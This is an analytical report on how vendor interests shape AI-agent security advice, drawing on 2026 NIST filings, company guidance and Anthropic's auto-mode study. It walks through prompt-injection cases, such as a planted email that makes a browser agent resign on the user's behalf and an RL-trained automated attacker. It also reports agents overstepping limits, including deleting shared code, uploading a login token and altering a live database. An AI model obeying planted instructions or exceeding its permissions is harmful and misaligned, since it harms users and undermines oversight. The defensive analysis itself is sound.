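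Three days later Cognition published *What We Learned Building Cloud Agents* (2026). The post repeats almost the same argument about kernels but omits the verdict on building in-house, and it ends with Cognition's hope that it will be useful to readers whichever way they decide. The security argument doesn't depend on that verdict, since a bank could accept the argument in full and then rent virtual machines from a cloud provider. In both versions Cognition also calls virtual machines the industry consensus for running untrusted code, without citing a source. Wallsten and Oh Lam list several filers who recommend isolation, including Red Hat, which sells a platform for running containers, but Cognition is the only one they describe as insisting on virtual machines.

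### Agents on the open web

In these cases a company promotes a control it sells. The sharpest commercial conflict in the docket is between companies that agree on agent identity as a control but disagree about who gets to use it.

Anthropic accepts that website owners should be able to recognise an agent that is browsing for someone, and that developers should therefore label their agents. But it worries that a labelled agent is easier to block or charge. If the companies that carry web traffic do this by default, developers who label their agents will lose access while those who disguise theirs keep it. This gives developers a reason to disguise their agents, so a standard meant to make agents more visible would make them less so. Anthropic adds that foreign developers may not follow American disclosure norms, so penalising disclosure would penalise American companies. It wants each website's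 owner to decide whether to block or charge agents, and it doesn't want the infrastructure that passes on agents' labels to become "a chokepoint".

Anthropic names no company, but Cloudflare fits the description best. It stands between visitors and a large share of the world's websites and filters traffic on the owners' behalf. In July 2025 it began blocking AI crawlers by default on new customers' sites and started testing a service that lets owners charge crawlers for each page. Crawlers gather pages for AI companies, whereas Anthropic is mostly concerned with agents that carry out tasks for a user, but charging either one depends on recognising automated visitors. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, Cloudflare asked in its own filing for agents to have verifiable credentials and cryptographic proof of their permissions, which a company in its position could check before letting an agent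 in.

Each position suits the company that holds it. Anthropic's browsing agents need access to websites, and Cloudflare's customers pay it to decide what gets in. Anthropic mentions this kind of interest only on the other side, writing that intermediaries may have "commercial interests of their own in the outcome". Since both companies have a stake, the arguments have to be judged on their merits.

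The default setting matters because most owners of small websites will never change it. Anthropic objects when an intermediary decides for the owner, but a default that admits all agents also decides for the owner, in favour of companies that make agents. Anthropic does not say what the default should be. An owner may also have hired Cloudflare to avoid dealing with every AI company individually, and a small site has little hope of negotiating a price by itself. Anthropic's complaint covers only fees that create no corresponding value for website owners, so it would not apply to a fee that mostly goes to the owner.

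The prediction that blocking automated visitors leads them to disguise themselves is plausible, but Anthropic supports it with reasoning rather than data. Testing it would require estimates of how many automated visitors identify themselves, both on sites that block them and on sites that don't. NIST asked for something close to this in question 4(e), but Anthropic's answer doesn't address the part about measuring traffic.

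Very little of this dispute concerns the kind of security that protects an agent's user from harm. Even if a travel website verifies an agent's credentials and charges it for access, the site may still contain a planted instruction, and the agent may follow it. NIST could standardise how agents identify themselves without endorsing either company's view of who may charge them.

### Where the seller's interest is a poor guide

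The makers of models and agents told NIST that better models alone will not solve the problem, so they were not simply recommending what they sell. Anthropic writes that no model will ever be perfectly robust to hostile input and that any design that depends on perfect behaviour will eventually fail. To defend against prompt injection, it combines training, classifiers and permission dialogues, assuming that each will miss something.

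Perplexity, which sells a search service and agents, explains the weakness in more detail. *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a version of the company's filing written partly by researchers at Purdue University. It describes how software marks each piece of text as coming from the system, the user or somewhere else, then combines the marks and the text into a single sequence. Training teaches the model to give some marks more authority than others, but nothing in its architecture enforces that ranking. Models also tend to give more weight to recent text, so a late instruction can override an earlier rule.

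Any detector that screens text for attacks before it reaches the model will struggle with false alarms when attacks are rare, a problem Li and colleagues call the base-rate fallacy. Suppose, using invented figures, that the office assistant reads a million emails and documents, of which 100 contain planted instructions. A detector that catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless text will raise 95 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. If the assistant discards everything the detector flags, it loses almost ten thousand legitimate messages. If it asks the employee about each one, she will soon stop checking.

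Li and colleagues therefore want at least one layer of ordinary, predictable code that blocks forbidden actions whatever the model produces. This could be a list of permitted tools, a limit on how many files an agent may delete, or a check on the details of a payment. In the office assistant, a few lines of code could block mail to any address outside an approved list, regardless of the wording of a supplier's email. They admit that detailed permissions are hard to write and maintain, and that nobody knows how to list in advance every legitimate thing an open-ended agent might need to do. Even so, any competent programmer can build what they recommend without buying a product.

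This admission is evidence against the simplest theory of vendor bias, but it is less damaging to Perplexity than it would be to a pure model maker, because Perplexity runs its services partly on other companies' models. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026) is a better test, because the big AI developers fund the organisation. It calls prompt injection "a currently unsolved weakness in large language models", a description that does not help those developers sell their models.

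Wallsten and Oh Lam go further and list the Forum, together with Perplexity, Elastic and the security firm CrowdStrike, among filers who want at least one fixed layer of enforcement outside the model. In its own letter, the Forum makes a milder request for a combination of fixed controls and "dynamic, reasoning-based defenses". It then credits AI developers with already building new defences, including fine-tuning methods and guardrails. The Forum therefore admits the weakness but also defends its members' approach to it. Someone who read only the review would think the Forum had conceded more than it did.

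Elastic, CrowdStrike and Anthropic all told NIST that model-level defences are not enough, even though their interests are opposed. Elastic and CrowdStrike sell tools that work outside the model, so they gain when customers distrust the model, while Anthropic gains when customers trust it. Their interests therefore can't be the main reason they agree.

Several controls have support from organizations that don't sell security products as well as from vendors that do. Wallsten and Oh Lam find that filers most often recommended a combination of least privilege, isolation and checks while the agent runs. Palo Alto Networks and Splunk, which sell security products, recommended it, and so did Autodesk, which sells design software. Splunk has an obvious commercial reason to say that standards for monitoring are underdeveloped, but the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, and Georgetown's Center for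 Security and Emerging Technology reported the same gap. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argued that limiting an agent's access leaves some risk that only oversight at runtime can address. Fisher (2026), who has nothing to sell, asserts in the subtitle of *Back to the Future*, a post on NIST's cybersecurity blog, that agents need "a strong identity foundation".

What an author works on seems to predict what they emphasize, even when no money is involved. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *Public Comment Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from a national-security think tank, dwells on hidden backdoors and Chinese state hackers. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from AI, wants guidance to start from deceptive and collusive behaviour by models. Neither would profit if NIST agreed.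 Selection would produce this pattern, which makes it harder to attribute Okta's emphasis on identity to sales alone.

Anthropic and Microsoft also told NIST that its definition of a security incident does not fit cases where an authorised agent causes harm. Their request for a wider definition is hard to explain by sales, since it gives them no product to sell and gives customers and officials more incidents to hold against them. In October, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) included a version of the idea. It defines a "control incident" as significant action that an agent takes without instruction from its operator or an attacker. The filings may have contributed, though the agencies had other reasons to think about agents that exceed their instructions.

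On regulation, by contrast, hardly any rivalry kept the companies honest. Almost every trade association in the docket asked for voluntary, flexible guidance. CCIA (2026), which represents computer and communications companies, warned that overly prescriptive rules could hold back useful agents without making them safer. TechNet, another industry group, told NIST that premature mandates could freeze security practice before anyone knows which techniques are best. Two banking associations wanted guidance that is "voluntary and technology-agnostic". Anthropic made much the same case.

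These groups may be right that it is too early to prescribe designs, because agents are changing quickly and a rule written around today's architecture could soon be out of date. But they would have reason to say so at any stage of the technology. Cybersecurity Dive reports that TechNet praised aviation regulators for setting standards for outcomes instead of dictating designs. Those standards are compulsory, however, and a manufacturer has to show that an aircraft meets them before it carries passengers. The example supports flexible rules but doesn't show that they should be voluntary.

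ACT, an association that represents app developers, warned that guidance written with the largest companies in mind could shut out small ones. Wallsten and Oh Lam found no other filer that raised this concern directly.

### Measuring the match

Since sellers and non-sellers recommend many of the same controls, counting recommendations won't reveal much. The difference, if there is one, should lie in what they put first. A simple measure compares the two groups for one control at a time:

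gap = (sellers who put the control first ÷ all its sellers) − (non-sellers who put it first ÷ all non-sellers)

A gap of 0 means that companies selling a control are as likely to rank it first as other filers are. A gap of 1 means that every seller ranks it first and no other filer does, and a negative gap means that sellers are less likely than other filers to rank it first. If 6 of 10 identity companies ranked identity first, and so did 14 of 70 other filers, the gap would be 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. Subtracting the other filers' share matters because a control that everyone ranks first may simply be important.

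The table applies this to nine filers: the six companies above, Anthropic, Perplexity and the Frontier Model Forum. These filers were hand-picked, so the results are illustrative and are not estimates for the whole docket.

| Control | Sellers who put it first | Non-sellers who put it first | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent identity | 3 of 3 | 0 of 6 | 1.0 |
| Monitoring | 1 of 1 | 0 of 8 | 1.0 |
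| Virtual machines | 1 of 1 | 0 of 8 | 1.0 |
| Deleting tools the agent doesn't need | no sellers | 0 of 9 | undefined |

Persona, Okta, GoDaddy, Elastic and Cognition were included because each led with a subject that conspicuously matched what it sells, which makes bias look total in the first three rows. A company that sells identity products but led with another subject would have been left out.

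Microsoft, Amazon and CrowdStrike all sell identity products, but Wallsten and Oh Lam associate Microsoft and Amazon mainly with extending NIST's existing frameworks, and CrowdStrike with enforcement outside the model. If the three companies put those points first in their filings, only 3 of 6 identity sellers led with identity, and the gap falls from 1.0 to 0.5.

The group of non-sellers is just as easy to change. The OpenID Foundation's *OIDF responds to NIST on AI agent security* (2026) announces a filing by a non-profit that publishes standards for logging in. The Foundation's community group on AI identity management wrote the filing, so identity probably came first. Counting the Foundation as a non-seller raises that group's share to 1 in 7, and the gap falls again, to 0.36. But the Foundation's standing depends on people adopting identity standards, and several identity companies support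 it, so it could also be counted with the sellers. The shares would then be 4 of 7 for sellers and 0 of 6 for non-sellers, a gap of 0.57, which is more than 50% larger.

Deciding who sells a control can be even harder. Cognition sells an agent that runs inside virtual machines, not the machines themselves. If that makes it a seller, Anthropic and Perplexity are sellers of isolation too, because they also sell agents that run in restricted environments. If the row for virtual machines covered isolation in general, counting all three as sellers would give 1 of 3 against 0 of 6, a gap of 0.33.

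It can also be unclear what a filer put first. Perplexity's closing list starts with threat modelling, although most of its argument builds toward the fixed layer of code. For the four companies covered here through Wallsten and Oh Lam's review, "first" means what the reviewers found most distinctive. That biases the result upward, because a reviewer summarising 80 filings will remember GoDaddy for its name service rather than for anything it wrote about least privilege.

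The nine filings in the table reveal little about the rest of the docket. Suppose it holds exactly 80 substantive filings, 18 from companies that sell identity products and 62 from everyone else. The table covers 3 of the sellers and 6 of the others, which leaves 15 sellers and 56 others unread. If all the unread sellers led with identity and none of the unread others did, the true gap (the sellers' share minus the others' share) would be 1.0. If all the unread others led with identity and none of the unread sellers did, the gap would be 3/18 − 56/62, or about −0.74. Neither extreme is likely, but the nine filings don't rule out either one. A confidence interval wouldn't help, because it requires a random sample.

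To remedy this, two people could independently read all 80 public filings in about two weeks, at an hour per filing. They would have to agree beforehand on who counted as a seller on 9 March and on what counts as putting a control first, and they should judge the recommendations with filers' names and products blacked out. They would also need to decide whether to count filings or companies, because CrowdStrike appears twice in the list, and Anthropic, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI each filed alone and are also members of the Frontier Model Forum. Other coalitions complicate the count too. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law announced comments from both the Cybersecurity Coalition and the Better Identity Coalition.

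Even a full count would give no figure for deleting unneeded tools, or for any other control that nobody sells. It would also count Anthropic as a company that doesn't sell identity products, and so miss its stake in the gatekeeper dispute. And a gap of any size could come from what vendors sincerely believe as easily as from marketing.

A second docket could help with that last problem. In November NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on agents and ways to reduce them, with comments open until 18 December. The two rounds won't match exactly, because the first asked a list of questions and the second asks for comments on a draft. But some companies will have started selling a new control since March. If they now rank it higher than they did then, and companies whose products haven't changed do not, marketing becomes the more likely explanation.

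## What companies' own guidance recommends: security firms, cloud platforms and AI labs compared

Someone who has to secure an AI office assistant is much more likely to read companies' customer guides and blog posts than their answers to NIST. These guides and posts can also end with a link to a product.

In March, Okta (2026) published a "blueprint" for companies that use agents. In September, it and partners including CrowdStrike and Amazon's cloud division issued a longer version, *Governing agentic execution* (Blueprint Alliance, 2026). *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* (2025), by the security-product firm Palo Alto Networks, is a guide to a list of agent risks that OWASP had just released. Microsoft explained its approach in October when it launched software called Guardian Agents, and Pogorelec (2026) reported this for a security news site in *Microsoft wants to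 limit AI agents’ permissions when they stray*. The labs' advice comes from OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), about the agent in its web browser, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), about a coding agent.

| Author | Control that comes first | Product named as the means | Who does the work | Firmest advice to hold back |
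| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Okta | Finding and registering agents | Okta for AI Agents | The customer's IT and security staff | Cut off an agent that misbehaves |
| Palo Alto Networks | Visibility of agents, tools and data | Prisma AIRS | The customer's security staff | Give the agent's tools least privilege |
| Blueprint Alliance | Logging | None, though its members sell many of the parts | The customer's staff and hired consultants | Match the controls to each agent's risk |
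| Microsoft, in Pogorelec | Knowing which agents exist and who owns them | Agent 365, Entra Agent ID, Project Perception | The customer's IT and security staff, with help from Microsoft's own agents | Contain an agent's access before it acts |
| OpenAI | Training the model to resist attacks | The browser agent itself | OpenAI, then the user | Stay logged out where possible, and avoid broad instructions |
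| Anthropic | A classifier that checks each risky action | Auto mode | Anthropic, then the user | Review high-stakes production changes yourself |

The AI labs come closest to telling people not to use agents for certain tasks. Okta and Palo Alto Networks name no task that companies should keep agents away from. All four companies would lose some business if customers kept agents away from some tasks, but OpenAI and Anthropic would lose more because they sell the agents.

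### Finding the agents

Palo Alto Networks advises customers to first gain visibility across their agents, tools, data and identities, then build an inventory, then check plugins and other components for tampering, and finally apply least privilege, policies and monitoring. Least privilege comes in the last of these four steps, although the company's first example is a good argument for starting with it. In that example, an attacker tricks an invoice-processing agent into emailing sensitive documents to an outsider. For this risk, the company lists least privilege for the agent's tools ahead of any monitoring. The agent's owner could stop it from emailing outsiders before buying anything.

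Palo Alto Networks writes that it can mitigate all ten risks on OWASP's list and presents Prisma AIRS as the way to do it. Its four closing "next steps" are to request an assessment, see a demo, download a datasheet and read about Prisma AIRS 2.0.

Other companies also start with an inventory of agents. Microsoft tells customers that securing agents "starts with visibility", because governance is guesswork without a list of agents. The first question in Okta's March blueprint is "where are my agents?", followed by what they can connect to and what they can do. These companies are best known for selling different things, so their agreement could mean that an inventory really matters most.

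But each of these companies also sells a tool for finding agents. Prisma AIRS discovers them, Okta detects "shadow" agents that employees have connected without telling IT, and Microsoft, Pogorelec reports, is expanding its software to recognise 60 types of agent that run on local machines. Each newly found agent may need an owner, an identity and monitoring, and the same companies sell tools for this. Their agreement could therefore come from a shared commercial interest as easily as from good judgement.

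Whether an inventory should come first depends on the reader. A bank with 50,000 employees can't restrict agents it doesn't know about, so it makes sense to look for them first. A small company that has set up one office assistant already knows what it has and would do better to start with the assistant's permissions. Google's advice to Android developers on excessive agency is about limiting permissions, and a developer can follow much of it without buying anything.

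Okta supports its blueprint with two figures from a report by Gravitee, which sells software for managing connections between programs: 88% of organisations report suspected or confirmed security incidents involving agents, and only 22% treat agents as independent entities with their own identities. Okta doesn't say whether the 22% had fewer incidents than the rest, which is the comparison that would support its advice. Readers will probably still infer that the missing identities led to the incidents. If both figures describe the same organisations, at least 10% (88 + 22 − 100) gave agents identities and still reported an incident. That is at least 45% of the organisations that gave agents identities.

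Okta and Palo Alto Networks mostly secure agents that other companies make, so they have few defaults of their own to discuss. Microsoft makes both agents and the platforms customers use to build them. In February, Microsoft (2026) warned that small misconfigurations, over-broad sharing and unauthenticated access can create real exposure. Customers make these mistakes, but where a platform's default permits broad sharing, its maker could change the default once instead of warning every customer.

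### What an identity layer can stop

The best account of what Okta is selling is Okta's *Securing the agentic enterprise* (2026), published in June. It follows one request through an invented company called Streamward. An employee asks a chat assistant a question. A coordinating agent passes the question to a second agent, which looks up the answer in a database. In the version without Okta, the second agent uses a shared account with broad, permanent access, and the database's log shows only that account. Okta changes the sequence as follows:

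1. The employee signs in, and Okta issues a token (a digital pass) in her name.
2. The coordinating agent sends that token to Okta and, after two exchanges, receives one that lets it call the second agent and nothing else.
3. The second agent's request to the database goes through a gateway, which repeats the exchange and gets a token that permits only reading.
4. The database receives a token that names the employee, both agents and the chat application.

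This fixes a weakness. Someone who steals the last token can't change the database with it or use it for long, and an investigator can see who started the chain. But suppose someone plants an instruction in a document the agent reads, telling it to send what it finds to an outside address. The agent has permission to read the document, so every token is valid, and the log attributes the request to an employee who asked an innocent question. Whether the data leaves depends on whether the agent can send messages. Okta can limit that too, but only if the customer thinks to set a limit.

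Okta's head of AI security, Harish Peri, goes further. In *How customer feedback shaped Okta for AI Agents* (Blass, 2026), an article on the company's website, he calls identity, access and authorisation the "only control" customers have over an agent that goes off and acts on its own. But customers have other controls, such as running the agent in a sandbox or giving it a mail tool with no delete function.

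Okta's chief executive, Todd McKinnon, had gone about as far in September 2025, when he told the company's annual conference that "AI security is identity security". Computer Weekly's *Okta CEO* (2025) also describes an incident that Okta cited to show the danger, in which hackers guessed the password "123456", got into a hiring bot used by McDonald's and exposed the personal data of millions of applicants. That was certainly an identity failure, but a password that weak would have been one on any system, with or without AI.

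A year later Okta's president, Eric Kelleher, complained that every vendor tells customers it is the "one-stop shop" that will fix everything. Anthony (2026), in *Okta builds shared architecture for agent runtime security*, reports this as the reason for forming the Blueprint Alliance. The complaint is fair, and it also applies to some of what Kelleher's colleagues had been telling customers.

### What changed when Okta wrote with partners

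Okta's March blueprint had three questions for customers. The Alliance's September document has four, and the new ones are what the agents are doing and how to respond when something goes wrong. Both relate to CrowdStrike's main business, which is detecting and responding to attacks. The partners may have asked for the change, or Okta may have made it after six more months of experience. The March blueprint already included logs and a "kill switch", but as features under the question of what agents can do.

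The Alliance's architecture in some ways resembles a list to which each vendor added its own control. It describes five kinds of gateway that an agent's traffic might pass through and notes that companies often deploy them together. One, the "agent gateway", shares its name with an Okta product. A long section covers consultancies, which would assess the customer, score its risks and run its reviews. The Alliance warns that without such an operating model, an architecture becomes "shelfware within a year".

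Other parts of the document are hard to explain by what Okta sells. The Alliance tells readers to set up logging first, then find their agents, then register them, so identity comes third. It asks for sandboxing throughout, which is not Okta's business. It also concedes that permissions that expire automatically, one of the main things Okta offers, "add limited control value on their own".

The Alliance is also franker than Okta about how much of this exists. It says that tracing authority from a person through several agents "remains an aspirational target given today's tooling", and cautions that its own scenarios are "not evidence of deployed outcomes". Okta's June article, published three months earlier, showed its product tracing authority this way for Streamward. Both could be true, because Streamward sends all the relevant traffic through Okta, which few real companies could do. But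 a customer who read only Okta's article would not learn how far the example is from ordinary practice.

A policy can restrict an agent that isn't registered. If a mail server requires a person to confirm every deletion, that rule applies to every agent that connects, whether or not a directory lists it. The Alliance is therefore wrong, as written, when it urges readers to register agents before restricting them because "A policy on an unregistered agent is a policy on nothing." The Alliance itself exempts agents on employees' machines and many short-lived helper agents from registration, and relies on containment for them. Registration does help when different agents need different permissions, since the server then has to identify each agent.

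Okta has also made some of its advice cheaper to follow. It now includes Agent SSO in its core login product, so customers can give certain agents an identity without buying the larger package, Okta for AI Agents. The feature also serves to introduce the paid package, since Okta explains that Agent SSO answers one question about agents and Okta for AI Agents "answers the rest". According to Biometric Update's *Okta pushes vendor-neutral identity governance for AI agents*, the company has extended the larger package to customers who use a rival's identity system, which reduces the risk of lock-in for those who follow its advice.

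### Launch dates and publication dates

Companies often publish guidance and announce products at the same time. Okta (2025) announced new capabilities for securing agents on 25 September 2025, the same day McKinnon equated AI security with identity security. Microsoft's *Ambient and autonomous security for the agentic era* (2025) moves from questions about protecting data and monitoring agents to the products the company was launching at its Ignite conference that week. The October 2026 launch of Guardian Agents came with advice to know, contain, protect and adapt.

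| Date | Product news | Advice given with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 September 2025 | First announcement of Okta for AI Agents | AI security is identity security |
| 18 November 2025 | Microsoft tools to observe, secure and govern agents | Security must be woven into everything, from chips to clouds |
| 16 March 2026 | Okta for AI Agents, available from 30 April | Answer the blueprint's three questions |
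| 7 August 2026 | Auto mode as the default in Claude Code, from 14 August | Don't rely on routine approval prompts |
| October 2026 | Microsoft's Guardian Agents | Know, contain, protect, adapt |

When a company publishes a document on the same day that it promotes a related product, the shared date does show that the document is part of a sales campaign. On 16 March Okta published the blueprint and called its product "the first and best implementation" of it. Nobody else had had a chance to implement the blueprint, which was Okta's own document rather than an outside standard.

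The guide's date can't show that Okta would have given different advice with nothing to launch. Companies save all kinds of announcements for their annual conferences, and they launch things so often that a guide's closeness to a launch is very weak evidence. Blass quotes Okta's chief product officer as saying the company now has a big launch every month. If launches are 30 days apart, a guide published on a random day will always be within 15 days of one, and about a week away on average.

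The order of events is more useful. Microsoft was already selling tools to "observe" agents in November 2025, so Guardian Agents, which came eleven months later, can't be the reason it tells customers to find out what agents they have. An earlier product, Agent 365, could be. This system for registering and governing agents has grown along with the advice, and CRN's *Microsoft’s Vasu Jakkal On Why AI Agents Need Human-Level Security Controls* (2026) reports that it began to cover agents on local machines in June. The order doesn't help much with Okta, whose identity business is older than its agent products. Its advice may follow from that business, but not from the April release in particular.

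Microsoft's guidance is harder to assess for bias because the company sells products at nearly every layer. Its Microsoft 365 E7 package combines the Copilot assistant with Agent 365, identity management and security software (Microsoft, 2026). A company that sells nine out of ten types of control would recommend something it sells 90% of the time even if it picked its recommendations at random. A match between recommendations and products is therefore weak evidence of bias at Microsoft and somewhat stronger evidence at Okta, which sells fewer types. It would be stronger evidence of bias if Microsoft's guidance left out the types of control it doesn't sell.

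Anthropic's advice on human approval is the closest example of a company changing its advice when its product changed, but new evidence arrived along with the new product.

### What the labs admit

OpenAI sells an agent that reads web pages and email, and in December 2025 it wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It gave the example of an attack on its own product. An attacker sends the user an email containing instructions to write a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent finds the email, takes the instructions as genuine and resigns on the user's behalf.

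OpenAI's automated attacker had found this exploit. The company describes the attacker as a language model trained by reinforcement learning, so it learns from which of its attacks succeed. It drafts a malicious text and sends it to a simulator, which shows how the browser agent would respond, including the agent's private reasoning. The attacker then revises the text and tries again, several times. OpenAI trains the browser agent against the attacks that worked. The company expects to stay ahead of outsiders partly because they can't see the agent's reasoning.

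This is also product match, in the form it takes at a lab. OpenAI gives most of its space to making the model more robust, which is what a model maker knows how to do and what an outsider mostly can't. The same tendency shows in OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, where developers learn to meet their accuracy target with "the best models available" and then find a link to a guide to choosing among OpenAI's models. (The guide's next step is to replace large models with smaller ones where possible, which saves the customer money.)

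The admission hurt OpenAI, but less than it might seem. It gave critics a headline, and The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* concluded that using agents for banking or confidential documents is hard to justify until someone fixes the flaw. However, OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* calls the defence a challenge across the whole industry, and customers have no reason to switch to a competitor with the same flaw. The admission also lowers expectations before anything goes wrong and gives customers a reason to want a supplier that keeps finding and fixing attacks.

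The Decoder also objects to OpenAI's comparison of prompt injection to scams. It argues that people can learn to spot a scam but only OpenAI can fix its model, so the comparison shifts responsibility to users. OpenAI returned to the comparison in March with *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), which reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, in which an attacker wins someone's trust instead of breaking in. This description is useful because it implies that a filter looking for suspicious phrases will miss many attacks, which is awkward for companies that sell such filters, but it doesn't settle who should be responsible for stopping them.

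In its December post, OpenAI takes on most of the security work itself and leaves three tasks to users. It advises them to keep the agent logged out of websites when the task allows, check confirmation requests carefully, and avoid instructions such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed". The first is good advice that applies the principle of least privilege, but OpenAI doesn't make logged-out browsing automatic. The third is more surprising, because it discourages users from handing over a whole inbox, which is one of the most attractive things an agent can offer.

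Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* is about as candid. It draws on an internal log of its agent's misbehaviour, which includes deleting shared copies of code after misreading an instruction, uploading an engineer's login token to a computing cluster, and trying to alter a live database. No attacker was involved. The agent was trying to help and went further than the user wanted. Anthropic had a good reason to keep quiet about these cases because its own model caused them, and an identity firm or a filter vendor would have had little reason to write about them.

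Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, recommends treating AI models as insider risks, because any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or be compromised. Pogorelec quotes this advice in an article about the launch of Microsoft's products for containing such risks. The advice could help Microsoft sell those products, even though it might seem to hurt its sales of access to models.

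### Human approval

Human approval changes who is at fault when something goes wrong. If the office assistant emails the price list to a stranger after the employee has pressed "approve", the log will record that she authorised it. She could have checked the recipient and the attachment, but the instruction that led the assistant to choose them was planted in a supplier's email that she never opened.

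Approval protects her better when the problem is easy to notice. She would probably catch a resignation letter to her chief executive. A price list going to an address that resembles a customer's is harder to spot, particularly if it is the fortieth approval request of the day.

Until August, Claude Code asked for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study that Anthropic published in February, looked at what users did about this. Among people with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with every action approved automatically. Among those with around 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent.)

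Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. Beginners check each step, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something looks wrong. That is plausible, but part of the increase in interruptions occurs because users who turn approval off can no longer stop the agent by refusing an action and have to interrupt it instead. The figures don't show whether the interruptions came in time. The experienced group also excludes anyone who quit after a bad accident early on. Anthropic also points out that some users may have wanted the agent to work more independently from the start and only later changed the settings to allow it.

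Interruption is also a poor defence against fast, irreversible actions, as Summer Yue found when OpenClaw began deleting her email.

Anthropic also concluded that the freedom users give models "lags behind what they can handle", a conclusion that suits a company selling agents. It compared its longest sessions, which ran for a little over 45 minutes, with an estimate by the research group METR that a model could do tasks that take a person about five hours. Anthropic acknowledges that the two figures measure different things. METR's estimate is also for tasks that the model completes half the time, and it doesn't measure what the model does to users' files when it fails.

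According to *Anthropic Measures AI Agent Autonomy in Real-World Use* (2026), a short summary of the study, Anthropic also advised governments to help people intervene instead of imposing rigid controls. A law requiring approval for every action would make Claude Code much slower to use, so Anthropic has an interest in opposing one.

It also had a replacement for user approval, called auto mode, in which a classifier (a language model) decides whether each potentially risky action may go ahead. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's reasoning or the web pages and files the agent has read. Instructions planted in those pages or files therefore can't reach it directly, and the agent's arguments can't influence it. If it blocks an action, the agent tries a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software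 goes back to asking the user for approval. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans on 14 August.

Anthropic's first argument for the change is that users approve 97% of permission prompts. This rate alone doesn't show that users review carelessly, because perfect reviewers would also approve 97% of prompts if only 3% were harmful. The company has better evidence from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the vendor running the study replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command.

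| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode stopped 89%. Together they would have stopped 943 of them, or 89.6%, so adding the testers to auto mode would have stopped very few extra commands.

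Anthropic describes reviewing as a habit that wears people down, and its figures partly support that. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. But they approved about 83% even early on, which tiredness can't explain. They may not have understood the commands, or may not have cared because they were working in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk. A developer looking after her own company's database would presumably do better, though we can't tell from this experiment by how much. Users also seem to pay attention when the question is worth asking, since they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval.

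Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing different work from those who chose auto mode.

Anthropic is more cautious about the comparison in its earlier article on how it built auto mode. It writes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully. Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, and the classifier missed 17% of them, which the company calls "the honest number". With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

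The same article shows a tradeoff between convenience and safety. The classifier has a quick first stage and a slower second stage that reconsiders whatever the first one flags. The first stage alone would miss 6.6% of the 52 cases and wrongly block 85 out of every 1,000 harmless actions. Adding the second stage cuts the wrong blocks to 4 per 1,000 but raises the misses to 17%. Anthropic chose the two-stage version, which interrupts users less. That may well be the right choice, because people who are constantly interrupted switch the protection off, and by the summer a quarter of interactive sessions were starting with permission checks disabled altogether.

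Fewer interruptions also help Anthropic's sales, because customers who leave its models running for longer use more of what it sells. Anthropic says auto mode makes it more practical to leave its newer models running for hours. It also reports that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes for review, although busier developers may have been quicker to adopt it.

Yet the change doesn't fit the idea that vendors push work onto their customers, because under auto mode Anthropic's classifier has to catch the mistakes that users had to catch under manual approval. When the classifier fails, the failure is harder to blame on an inattentive employee. Anthropic also stopped charging subscribers for the extra computing the classifier needs. It still tells them to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, so they keep some of the responsibility.

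In late October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other apps. Its published figures come from Claude Code, where a dangerous action is often a command that deletes or uploads something. They don't show how well the classifier would judge an email from an office assistant, where the harm may come from one number that the recipient was not supposed to see.

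## Guidance from authors with no security product to sell

If vendors put inventories, identity or classifiers first because they sell them, authors who sell none of these should start somewhere else, and most do. Government agencies, think tanks and independent researchers usually begin with what an agent can reach, and a few say explicitly that some jobs should not go to an agent. But these authors have their own interests, and some developed their advice with vendors taking part.

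### What governments advise

Six agencies wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published in May 2026. They are the Australian Signals Directorate, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

The agencies discuss excess privilege before any other risk. In their example, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and checks its permissions only once, at launch. An intruder takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and can then do everything the agent can, including changing contracts and approving payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out each step. The agencies blame weak identity controls as well as excess access, and write that identity is "every bit as important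 as privilege". In this example, though, every system correctly identifies the agent, and narrower access would have limited what the intruder could do.

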